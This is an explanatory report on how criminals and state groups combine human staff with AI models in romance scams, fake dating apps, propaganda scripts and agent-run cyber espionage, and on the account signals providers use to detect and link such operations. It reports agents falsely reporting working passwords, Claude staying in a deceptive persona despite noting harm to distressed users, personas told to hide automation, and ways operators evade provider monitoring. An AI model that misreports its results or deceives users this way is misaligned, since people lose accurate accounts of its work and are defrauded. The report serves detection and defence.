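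Google found it more effective to check people as they logged in. If a login looked unusual, the user had to answer questions or prove that they had the phone already registered to the account. A hijacker could easily buy access to some phone, but the phone test required the victim's own, which makes it much stronger than the phone check at registration. However, it can't expose fraudsters who open accounts themselves and register their own phones.

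The hijackers adapted when Google changed its defences. In October 2011, they mass-deleted the emails of 46 percent of the victims whose passwords they changed, which made it harder for those victims to warn friends. Google then made it possible to restore deleted messages during account recovery. By November 2012, the share had dropped to 1.6 percent.

### Holding the conversation

Romance-baiting scams need far more labour. Someone befriends or courts the victim by text for weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders about the compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal groups run these scams. Thirty were senior or specialist staff, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The other 115 were low-level workers, most of them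 survivors of human trafficking.

An operator may also be a victim. Criminal groups lured or forced many of the workers into the compounds and threatened them with violence if they missed quotas. The groups also kept them in debt by overcharging for basic needs, and one insider described a bill for "breathing seaside air".

The researchers divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker. In the hook stage, workers send large numbers of opening messages and ask those who reply about their jobs, families and investment experience. The scam team uses the answers to decide whom to pursue, much as the Google hijackers used the contents of a mailbox. In the line stage, workers build trust by following scripts and a detailed false biography. They must then pass the victim to senior staff for the sinker stage, in which the victim pays.

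In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the first two stages. The paper's abstract applies this figure to scam labour in general, but a single division is too little evidence for that. The handover to senior staff is better supported, because it came up throughout the 145 interviews.

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in rough drafts to improve the tone, translated messages into languages they didn't speak, and entered a victim's recent messages to get a suggested reply. Fewer than 35 percent described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once.

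No interviewee reported a model handling the whole trust-building stage. The main reason insiders gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for an API. That comparison dates from 2024 and 2025, and Gressel and colleagues expect it to change as models become cheaper and police put more pressure on the compounds. The Cambodian dating scam that OpenAI found was already using a chatbot for the opening conversation. The interviews may underestimate automation because the researchers found many interviewees through aid groups and survivor networks, which are unlikely to hear much about an operation that has replaced most of its workers with software.

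### Can a model do the trust-building?

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment on WhatsApp to test whether a language model could replace the workers. They told volunteers they would be chatting with two people, but one was a model inside software that made its timing and typing look human. Both partners followed a programme based on scammers' playbooks, without the romance. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

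Of the 22 people who finished, 46 percent (about ten) installed the app the model recommended and 18 percent (about four) installed the one the human recommended. Volunteers also reported trusting the model more than the human, on a score combining several questionnaires (p = 0.007, so a difference this large would be unlikely if volunteers trusted both partners equally).

The experiment shows that a model can pass as a friend for a week, even with people who have no reason to suspect one, but it is much weaker evidence that models do the job better than scammers. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, whereas a compound worker may have months of practice. The human suggested a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool, which some volunteers may have found more useful. The model's availability may also have mattered, since it usually answered within minutes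 and volunteers sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. Installing a free app for someone you met through a university study is also a much smaller commitment than sending them your savings.

An operation has a reason to replace its workers with a model that is only about as good at scamming, if the model costs less. Existing filters would do little to stop such an operation. The researchers ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used filters, Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API, and none of them flagged any. The messages are friendly and supportive, so a filter that blocked them would also block many messages between real friends.

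Insiders thought the final stage, when senior staff take the victim's money, was too important to automate. This stage is short, a mistake can waste weeks of work, and the person in charge has to answer the victim's doubts as they arise. The senior staff may therefore leave few traces with an AI provider. If a provider detects a compound from the compound's chat drafts and translations, most of the accounts probably belong to junior workers, some of whom are there against their will.

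## How people and AI models share the work in documented operations

Senior staff sometimes leave traces with a provider. In the Cambodian dating scam, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", the people who pressed victims for money drafted their messages in ChatGPT. The scammers also used it to write daily reports on how much each victim might still pay. OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of such cases after banning the users. In some of these operations, people take over from a chatbot or work alongside AI personas. In others, one person leaves nearly everything to a script, or a few people supervise agents.

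### People who take over from a chatbot

Date Bait was a scam that offered young men in Indonesia the services of a fake dating agency called Klub Romantis. Its staff typed prompts into a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, while software sent requests through one API customer's account. The table shows the stages a victim went through, as OpenAI describes them.

| Stage | Who dealt with the victim | What happened |
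|---|---|---|
| Advert | Nobody | Staff wrote the text with ChatGPT and paid to show it to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining |
| First chat | A chatbot posing as a receptionist | The chatbot offered a menu of women and relationships, then sent the man to Telegram |
| Courtship | "Receptionists", a mixture of staff and software | The conversation became more romantic and sexual, and the receptionist invited the man to join a dating platform |
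| "Missions" | A "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate | The man made larger and larger payments, for example for a VIP card or a hotel deposit |
| The "kill" | Staff | The scammers invented a last set of fees, collected what they could and blocked him |

The chatbot sent the man to a receptionist on Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code, presumably so the staff could tell which advert he had answered. Once he seemed to trust the agency, the receptionist passed him to the mentor. OpenAI compares the arrangement to a sales programme, and the scammers' departments had corresponding names: Lead Generation, Reception Team and Supervisor Team. Software dealt with the men who clicked on an advert and might never pay, so the mentors could concentrate on those more likely to. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, junior workers did that early sorting manually.

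OpenAI could see an unusually large part of this operation. Staff pasted messages from the scam into ChatGPT and used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. One status report listed each victim, the staff responsible for him and his estimated "kill" value. In isolated cases, users told ChatGPT that they were scam workers, and one user seeking tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". The scammers also asked how to connect their software to OpenAI's API. Such questions might help an investigator link staff's manual use of ChatGPT to the operation's automated use of the API, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it made that link here. OpenAI could not see the payments, or Telegram messages that nobody had copied into ChatGPT.

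Other scam networks use less automation. The second Cambodian network, which OpenAI investigated after WhatsApp's tip, ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. OpenAI mentions no chatbot in any of them. Staff apparently held the conversations themselves and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that only drafted replies for romance scammers, who found the victims and carried on the conversations themselves. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month. It used several companies' models and advertised Anthropic's model, Claude, as the "high EQ model". Anthropic would have seen the requests that reached it through the bot, but not who was behind each one. It learned of the bot from an independent researcher.

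### People and AI personas in the same app

A studio in China ran a network of more than 20 dating apps where users encountered software and people at the same time, whereas Date Bait's victims encountered software first and people later. Anthropic calls the studio GTG-15001 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for actors who abuse AI). About three quarters of the profiles that a user swiped through were personas running on Claude, and the rest belonged to real people. The studio advertised the service as fully human.

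In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages. That averages roughly two messages a second, and at most 94 per person.

The app had three personas for every worker, but that ratio counts profiles and doesn't measure how much of the work people did. The studio recruited its workers by invitation and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. They were there mainly to do what the personas couldn't. If a user suspected a bot, a worker could join a live video call or follow the user on social media to show that a real person was involved. For text messages, a small model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one to send it, so a model wrote some of the messages that real people sent. The tap also stopped any reply that Claude was about to send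 automatically, so a conversation could apparently switch between Claude and a worker from one message to the next.

No single conversation revealed the deception, because an honest app could produce the same transcript word for word. For example, two apps might both instruct Claude to play Mia, a nurse who likes hiking. One tells its customers that Mia is an AI character, while the other advertises real singles and charges for messages. On either app, a user might ask Mia about her weekend and hear about a walk in the hills. Customers of the first app know this is fiction, but the second app is using it to defraud people.

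The studio instructed its personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. These instructions don't prove fraud, because a roleplay service may also want its characters to stay in role, but they are a good reason to check how the app presents itself to customers. In a small number of sampled exchanges, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in character.

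Better evidence came from outside the conversations, in two features that an honest companion app doesn't need. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and Anthropic describes developer documentation for a feature that changed what an app displayed while an app store was reviewing it. The studio's system also tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

The other AI companies whose models the studio used probably had even less evidence of misuse, because a request to edit a portrait or suggest a short reply looks harmless. Anthropic also could not see the full volume of messages in any single account, because most of the studio's accounts belonged to relay networks.

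### One person and a script

The dating studio needed workers because its customers wanted to meet someone. An operation that only publishes material can run with far fewer people. In the case Anthropic labels GTG-54006, one person in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District ran a fake-news operation supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024.

Each request from the person's program to Claude was for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator, all in Bengali or matched to the Bengali stories. The results went into cloud folders and became audio and video, and a second script queued the videos for YouTube. The intended audience was rural supporters of the party who could not read well. The person did almost all of their work before the first request, when they wrote the software, chose emotive themes and obtained accounts. Anthropic found little human oversight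 after that.

The program rotated through 29 accounts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or 100 batches. If the program spread these evenly, each account produced only three or four batches. A provider checking only for unusually heavy use might have missed them, but comparing the accounts would have revealed the same odd request in all of them.

A fixed format proves little by itself. Anthropic also describes a user in Kenya who asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time, many of them praising a government minister, and who used the same template to promote shops. In the Bangladeshi case, the content was decisive, though few operators can be expected to label their work so clearly. The program was called "fake_news_3.py", and the person had written that "no one knows the news is fake".

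The image prompts probably went to another company's model. Videos that matched the output appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Anthropic could not identify every channel involved and found no sign of a wider audience. It expects the person to return with new accounts and has built detectors based on the program's behavior.

### People who supervise agents

The Bangladeshi script repeated one task, but an agent can choose its next step from the results of the last one, so people can hand over work they could not have scripted in advance. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, that attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed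 a handful of successful break-ins.

People chose the targets. Software built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then divided each attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to several copies of the model. These agents needed a person's approval to move from exploring a network to attacking it, to use stolen passwords on particularly sensitive systems, and to finalize which data to take. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

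Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based this on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work, so the figure is rough. The figure is also weak evidence of who was in charge, because a person who spends only ten minutes approving an attack still decides that it will happen.

The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its busiest, the group sent several requests a second, far more than a person could type, though a legitimate security firm's software might send them just as fast.

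The model's mistakes also kept people involved. Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. In 2025, Anthropic regarded such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

In the Russian espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, AI agents handled much of the phishing, monitored whether security products recognised the group's tools, and rebuilt tools that had been exposed. The human operator mainly revised the agents' written instructions, rather than approving individual steps as the Chinese group's operators had. Anthropic found more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

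Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the same method of theft and malware delivery, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's report supports the account of how the group reached its victims, but the evidence for how the operator and the agents divided the work comes only from Anthropic's records.

Supervision of this kind doesn't require a government's resources. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates whose agents searched for software flaws around the clock. Part of their system produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in one month.

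In November 2026, Google reported an intrusion by AI agents in which its analysts believe no human took part at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that studies newly published security fixes, works out which flaws they repair and attacks automatically. This is the clearest exception so far to the pattern in Anthropic's cases, where people still made the main decisions.

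People had still set the system up. A configuration file included instructions in Russian on where to enter the API keys that gave the software access to AI models. Data on the attackers' server suggested a focus on French websites in media, entertainment and education, which someone may have chosen. The system combined commercial models with models running on computers the attackers controlled, so each provider would see only the requests to its own model.

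### What hackers usually ask for

Operations that hand a whole attack to agents may be a small part of the misuse that providers find, although they attract the most attention. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

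About 69 percent of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, had used it for lateral movement, the spread from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Most users therefore got help with preparation and, if they reached lateral movement at all, did it by other means. Yet 80 percent had used Claude Code, so using an agent doesn't imply that the agent ran the attack. Users of the chat app, the API and the coding agent did not differ significantly in risk.

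The researchers scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

Part of this increase is probably real. Users asked somewhat less often for help building tools and more often for help inside networks they had already entered. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify. If investigators got better at documenting serious attacks during the year, the share of risky accounts would have risen even if hackers had behaved as before.

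The researchers also state that the number of hackers using AI is growing, but that doesn't follow from a rising share of risky accounts. They give no separate totals for the two halves of the year, and they use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably. In a study of this kind, someone like the Bangladeshi propagandist, who had 29 accounts, could be counted as many different actors.

The Chinese espionage group did receive the maximum score of 100, even though it had used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users did. Guru and colleagues attribute its score mainly to how its agents combined the techniques into a continuous attack. A simple count of suspicious requests would not have shown that difference.

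### What providers' case reports leave out

Anthropic's September 2026 report differs from the 832 accounts. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. The two reports cover only partly overlapping periods, so hackers may have changed how they use AI. But much of the difference could be because Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases it had found, which it warns "aren't typical misuse".

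An operation appears in an AI company's report only if its operators used the company's model, the company caught them, and its staff thought the case worth publishing. The published cases are good evidence that a particular division of work between people and models exists, but they can't show whether scams like Date Bait outnumber one-person scripts, or whether either is becoming more common, because nobody knows how many operations the companies missed or left out.

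Careless operators are probably overrepresented in documented cases. OpenAI learned about a very large Chinese influence effort because one user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local computers. The same user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Later reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. If the user had edited the reports in a word processor, OpenAI might have seen little more than the refused request.

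The other models an operation uses are just as easy to miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the people OpenAI bans increasingly seem to use several models. In one case, a probably Russian group used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for another company's model.

People can also do more of the work than a provider can see in its records. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. The operatives used ChatGPT to help run the campaign, but much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local researchers. OpenAI believes these researchers worked in good faith, without knowing who employed them. If they had used ChatGPT for their research, their accounts would have looked like any other researcher's.

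Figures about damage are less reliable than figures about usage. Anthropic could count the dating apps' messages in its own records, but OpenAI relied on the scammers' figures for Date Bait. OpenAI's report describes the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but its section on impact says only that the scammers may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time, who had not necessarily paid anything. The report also converts a demand for 20.5 million rupiah into $12,000, when it was worth about $1,200 at early 2026 exchange rates.

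Agents add another source of error, because a log may include a model's false report of success. An investigator who took Claude's output in the Chinese espionage campaign at face value would have thought that some of the group's passwords worked when they didn't.

Evidence from victims can correct some of these distortions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the use of Google's own model, Gemini, and on investigations at organisations that hackers have attacked. These investigations allow the group's analysts to find operations that relied on other companies' models. CyberInsider reports one such tracker's finding that a criminal used a team of agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours. But this evidence comes from organisations that discovered and investigated a break-in, so it may miss romance scams, which mostly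 happen to individuals.

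## Signals inside a single account

An AI provider's records show when an account was active, what its user typed and how the requests changed over time. OpenAI and Anthropic have published many examples of suspicious patterns in such records, but these examples can't show how often the same patterns occur in innocent accounts.

Finding one deceptive account that orders social media posts in batches of 50 proves only that the pattern occurs in abuse. To measure the signal's precision, a provider would have to count all the accounts that do this and investigate a sample of them. The case reports by Anthropic and OpenAI contain no such counts. Of the signals in the table, only regular timing and account history have published error rates, and those come from Twitter. A provider can't expect the same rates among its own customers, because many of them openly use automation.

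| Signal | What a provider can measure | Innocent customer who looks the same | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular timing | How predictable the gaps between requests are | Firm whose software sorts its mail | Error rates, from Twitter |
| Account history | Age and growth in use | Start-up that joined last week | Error rates, from Twitter |
| Working hours | Activity by hour and weekday | Freelancer with clients abroad | Case reports |
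| Language that contradicts a claimed location | Language and script of the prompts | Migrant or translator | Case reports |
| Templates and batch sizes | Wording and quantities that recur | Marketing agency | Case reports |
| Typed prompts alongside API calls | The same task in both | Developer testing a prompt | Case reports |
| Standing instruction files | Long passages repeated across sessions | Newspaper with a style guide | Case reports |
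| Office paperwork | Staff reports, quotas and targets | Call centre | Case reports |
| Very consistent personas | Variation in opinion and tone | Party press officer | One experiment, without an error rate |
| Sudden change in use | Current requests against past ones | Company with a new product | Case reports |

### Working hours

In a case OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook", a small set of ChatGPT accounts was mostly active during business hours in mainland China. The users drafted emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to give paid advice to Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong company. They also asked where US federal offices were and how to install face-swapping software.

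To find such a pattern, a provider counts an account's prompts by hour and weekday and looks for the quiet periods. These can suggest the user's time zone but not where in that zone the user is. Beijing shares its time with Hong Kong, Singapore and Perth, so the hours in this case were consistent with the company's claimed address. They would be better evidence against a user who claimed to live in Texas, where the Chinese working day falls mostly in the evening and at night, although someone in Texas who works nights could produce the same pattern.

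Hybrid operations can leave a more complicated pattern because scripts keep running after staff stop work. If both use one account, its activity may show a busy working day and a steady flow of requests at night. According to Anthropic, the Chinese espionage group that included two undergraduates had thirteen agents collecting public documents on a schedule, and some of its work continued while the operators were away. Counting typed prompts separately from automated ones would make the operators' working hours easier to see.

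Shift work also makes an account's hours of activity harder to interpret. Two consecutive eight-hour shifts on a shared account keep it busy for 16 hours a day, which looks like one person who hardly sleeps. A legitimate shared account, such as one at a hotel reception desk, would show the same pattern.

### Languages that don't match the story

The users' writing counted against the Hong Kong address. They prompted in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, whereas people in Hong Kong typically use Traditional ones. This is modest evidence about any one person, since many people who work in Hong Kong grew up on the mainland.

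The content of the emails was also a signal. The users asked for urgent subject lines, flattering references to the recipient's career, and offers of generous pay for vaguely described work. They always tried to move the recipient to a video call. OpenAI nevertheless acknowledges that some of the requests resembled ordinary recruitment, and concludes only that the accounts may have been trying to recruit people for a foreign power.

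OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a clearer mismatch, between the language of the prompts and the language of the output. In the campaign it calls "Data Center Bandwagon", users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments by supposed Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Such operations produce this mismatch because people write instructions in their own language and have the model write in the audience's.

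A change in the language of an account's prompts can reveal a supervisor. OpenAI describes a user, probably in Russia, who wrote propaganda about Africa and normally prompted in English, but occasionally pasted in instructions in Russian and attributed them to a manager. A provider that recorded only the account's main language would have missed those instructions.

An exporter in Shenzhen who asks in Chinese for English product descriptions uses the same combination of languages as Data Center Bandwagon, but isn't pretending to be a worried resident of Ohio. A detector therefore has to read both the prompt and the output, and compare the prompt with the identity that the output is meant to support.

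Many of these users also hid their location with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through a server elsewhere so that the provider sees that server's address. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Russian users who did this while promoting a dubious think tank. But OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, so anyone using ChatGPT there has to hide their location. A student in Shanghai who uses a VPN to get homework help breaks the access rule without deceiving anyone else.

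Hiding an IP address also does little to conceal users who talk about themselves. The users of three accounts belonging to Iranian propaganda institutions accessed Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their locations, employers and roles in conversation. Anthropic could check some of those details against public sources.

### Fifty posts at a time

A template can prove very little, as one Kenyan user's requests show. The user asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time and supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, which Claude turned into 50 posts with a character count for each. Often the user had already drafted all 50 and wanted them to sound more natural. Many of the posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election.

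The user ran the same template, word for word, for retail brands. In one session, the user turned an advertisement into a set of tweets that looked spontaneous, with a link in every fifth one. A detector trained to recognise the template would flag both the retail and the political campaigns. Disguised advertising may also mislead people, but it is a different offence from inventing public support for a minister. An honest agency might also ask for 50 versions of an advert to publish under the client's own name.

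The political work differed in its subject and in an explicit instruction to make the posts look like grassroots opinion rather than a coordinated campaign. Anthropic began investigating the account because OpenAI passed on a tip about repeated abuse of OpenAI's own service, not because of the batch size. The posts apparently reached no real audience.

Fixed quantities suit a hybrid operation because they make work easy to hand over. In several sessions, the Kenyan user received the posts in a panel with a button for copying them all. The users behind "Tech and Tariffs", the second campaign in OpenAI's June report, also asked for set numbers of short, colloquial comments. One user called the accounts that posted such material a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters.

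Software needs a fixed format even more than people do. A French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles. According to Anthropic, every prompt specified the same data structure, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. An online shop that generates its product pages automatically would set very similar requirements, because its software also has to separate the title from the text.

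Some templates are rarer than others. Many people would independently choose a round number like fifty, but few would choose the exact mixture of headlines, stories and image prompts that the Bangladeshi program requested. A rare template is mainly useful for recognising the same operator again, and doesn't show that the first account to use it is dishonest.

### Typing and programming the same task

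Operators who automate a task still have to write the software, repair it and deal with the cases it can't handle. They may do this in a chat window while the software sends its own requests through an API. To detect the combination, a provider can look for the same persona, product name or unusual phrase in both the chats and the API requests.

In the Date Bait scam, staff typed into ChatGPT while an API customer's chatbot greeted the victims. The Data Center Bandwagon operators used the chat window to automate work on other companies' platforms. OpenAI reports that they asked for code to log in to several social networks and manage interactions there. They also had ChatGPT extract usernames, add links and prepare the results for spreadsheets.

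An account that tests a prompt by hand before automating it might belong to nearly any developer, since this is sensible practice. In the study of 832 banned accounts, hackers' risk scores did not differ significantly by how they accessed the model.

The combination of manual and automated work is more useful for interpreting other evidence. A request for a flirtatious reply could come from a legitimate companion app, but it looks much more suspicious if staff at the same business also type questions about how much more a named customer can be made to pay. In Date Bait, though, the manual and automated work ran through separate accounts, so nobody could have made this comparison from one account alone.

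### Instructions that return in every session

Agent sessions normally start without memory, so users often keep standing instructions in a file that their software loads each time. A provider can detect such files by looking for long passages that recur almost word for word across sessions. Hybrid operations have a strong reason to use these files, since a few people can set the rules once and leave the agents or junior staff to apply them.

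Anthropic found a signal of misuse inside a single account in an influence operation it linked to United Arab Emirates officials. The user maintained an AI persona called "Deadshot", and in hundreds of sessions a master file gave it the same task of breaking up the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The file also named senior officials who were to receive the work.

Another operation supported the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its members used a shared agent platform where each workspace had its own memory files. The files contained banned words, approved sources, rules for managing social media accounts and advice on avoiding detection. The agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session.

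Legitimate users also repeat the same instructions across sessions. A newspaper's style guide lists banned words and preferred sources, and programmers routinely give coding agents a file of house rules. The contents of the instructions can be excellent evidence, because operators who want an agent to pursue a goal unsupervised have to describe the goal, though they can describe it dishonestly. The Chinese dating studio's instructions read like those of a normal companion app, and repeating them across thousands of sessions would not have made the fraud easier to detect.

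### Office paperwork

Managers in an operation with employees use AI models for much the same tasks as other managers do, so a provider can look for staff reports, quotas, pay records and lists of targets. In the Argentine campaign that OpenAI calls "Trolling Stone", a hired user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that required every fake account to post 20 times a day and the user to send daily progress updates.

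Internal reports that staff write or edit with a model can reveal parts of an operation they carried out without it. The Data Center Bandwagon users had ChatGPT edit work reports that discussed how to build believable Facebook personas, keep backup accounts and stop the platform from noticing coordination. The Russian operation behind the fake research centre in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators create campaign material with its models, so a detector that searched only for propaganda would have missed most of their activity on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* treats internal reporting as a distinct activity in both the Russian case and an Iranian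 one.

Legitimate offices produce large numbers of similar documents. A call centre sets daily quotas, and a press office sends its director a summary of the morning's news. One Chinese operation used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more foreign articles a day into government briefings. Anthropic took that volume as a sign of bureaucratic work, but a commercial media-monitoring service could easily match it. The briefings were suspicious because of their contents, which included lists of dissidents and recommendations for action that only a state could take.

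Operators can also disguise the political purpose of their documents. A Russian-speaking media coordinator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write job descriptions, a scoring system for articles and a three-strike dismissal process for a radio station. The contracts required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the coordinator relabelled it in neutral terms and continued to use it. The relabelled scoring system could have passed for ordinary editorial standards.

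### Are AI personas too consistent?

The signals so far depend on what users ask for. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, proposes looking at the output instead, because an AI persona may hold its opinions and tone more steadily than a person would.

The experiment used eight personas, such as a far-right one that was aggressive and sarcastic, and four small models that can run on a good home computer. Each model played each persona in 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. In each discussion, the model replied once to the original post and once to the comment the poster had found most persuasive, which produced 11,520 replies. A language model graded how well each reply matched its persona's ideology, on a scale from 0.9 to 4.6.

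The grades varied little from topic to topic, with a standard deviation of about 6 percent of the mean for the median persona. Olejnik calls this excessive consistency and suggests that accounts with very stable views and rhetoric deserve scrutiny.

The results don't show that the consistency is excessive, because the study graded no human writers for comparison, and real partisans can be extremely predictable. The scale may also have hidden some variation. In the replies to persuasive comments, the aggressive far-right persona averaged 4.5 or 4.6 with every model, so its grades had almost no room to rise. The grader was a version of one of the four models tested, and it was given the persona each reply was supposed to represent. Olejnik also cites contrary evidence from Kovač and colleagues, who found that most of the models they tested expressed personal values less stably than people do.

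The two personas whose grades varied most were both extreme, although Olejnik suggests that extreme personas are more consistent than moderate ones. For a far-right persona with an empathetic, analytical style, the standard deviation of the grades was about 23 percent of the mean.

The experiment included no text that people had edited, so it is unclear whether the pattern would survive in a hybrid operation. That probably depends on the editing. In two of the influence operations that OpenAI describes, someone removed the long dashes from AI-written articles before publication, apparently to make them look human. Removing dashes doesn't change the opinions in an article. A scam worker who rewrites each message for a particular victim would add more variation, and several workers sharing one persona would add even more. A strict manager could reduce variation by correcting everyone's drafts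 towards the same political line.

Editing the output afterward matters less to a provider, which still has the original. The provider also has the prompt, in which the user asked for a sarcastic far-right persona, so it has little need to infer the persona from thousands of replies. Consistency across replies would be more useful to a social platform, which sees only the posts, but the platform would have to avoid flagging press officers who repeat their party's position as part of their job.

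### A stolen key in a legitimate account

Using any of these signals means assuming that the account belongs to whoever is using it. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request so the provider knows which account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can use the model through that customer's account.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to release it, took AI keys from several organisations they had broken into. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. According to Anthropic, the attacker's work with it included breaking into a French retail chain, probing an identity platform, continuing an attack on a nonprofit and developing a shop for stolen payment cards. All of this would have appeared in the provider's records under the name of the key's rightful owner.

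Comparing a hijacked account's current requests with its past ones is a better test than checking identity or payment, because the account's owner is genuine. For example, a hotel-booking company might have used a model for a year to answer guests' questions in Dutch. If requests made with its key suddenly become French instructions for searching a retailer's network, the language and the subject have both changed, and probably the hours and software too. The change is suspicious even though many legitimate security firms send similar instructions every day.

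An intruder is harder to notice when the account's owner is still using it. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the requests with the owners' normal traffic. Suppose an owner sends 100,000 requests a day and an intruder adds 500. The total rises by only 0.5 percent, well within ordinary variation, so a check on volume would miss it. A check on subject matter might catch the intruder if it examined small groups of requests instead of an average for the whole account.

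Innocent customers also change their habits. A company may launch a product, hire a developer in another country or pay a security firm to test its network, and a security test could look very much like the use of a stolen key. The provider can ask the account's owner about the requests, an option it lacks when the customer is dishonest. If the owner knows nothing about them, the remedy is to replace the key.

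### Accounts with nothing to find

Some accounts in an abusive operation contain no suspicious requests. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. A detector that caught only the drone project would have a recall of 11 percent if all nine accounts count as abusive, or 100 percent if only the ninth does.

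The group used rented servers to hide its location, but any freelancer in Russia who wanted to use Claude would also have had to get around the location restriction. A reviewer who opened one of the eight accounts would have had no reason to suspect a weapons project, and the accounts drew attention only because they were connected to the ninth.

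## Linking accounts that belong to one operation

To catch accounts like those eight, a provider has to look for what they share with an account it already suspects. Linking means inferring from such shared features that several accounts belong to one operation. It is easiest to picture as a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that share a payment card, a device, an internet address, a creation time or a long passage of prompt text.

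The simplest way to link accounts is to treat all accounts connected by shared details, directly or through other accounts, as one operation. If account A paid with the same card as B, and B logged in from the same laptop as C, this method groups all three, even though A and C have nothing in common. Mathematicians call such a group a connected component.

Grouping accounts that are connected through a chain of links can find accounts that a direct comparison would miss, but a single false link can cause thousands of errors. If a provider has correctly grouped 200 accounts from a scam and 300 from a marketing firm, one false link between the groups merges them and creates 60,000 false pairs. Most of the work is therefore deciding which links to trust.

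### Why a rare trait counts for more

Two accounts that use the same unusual payment card are more likely to be connected than two that use the same popular browser. A standard formula from information theory puts a number on the difference. If n of a provider's N accounts have a trait, a match on that trait has a weight of

log₂(N/n)

bits. The table applies the formula to some invented traits in a population of one million accounts.

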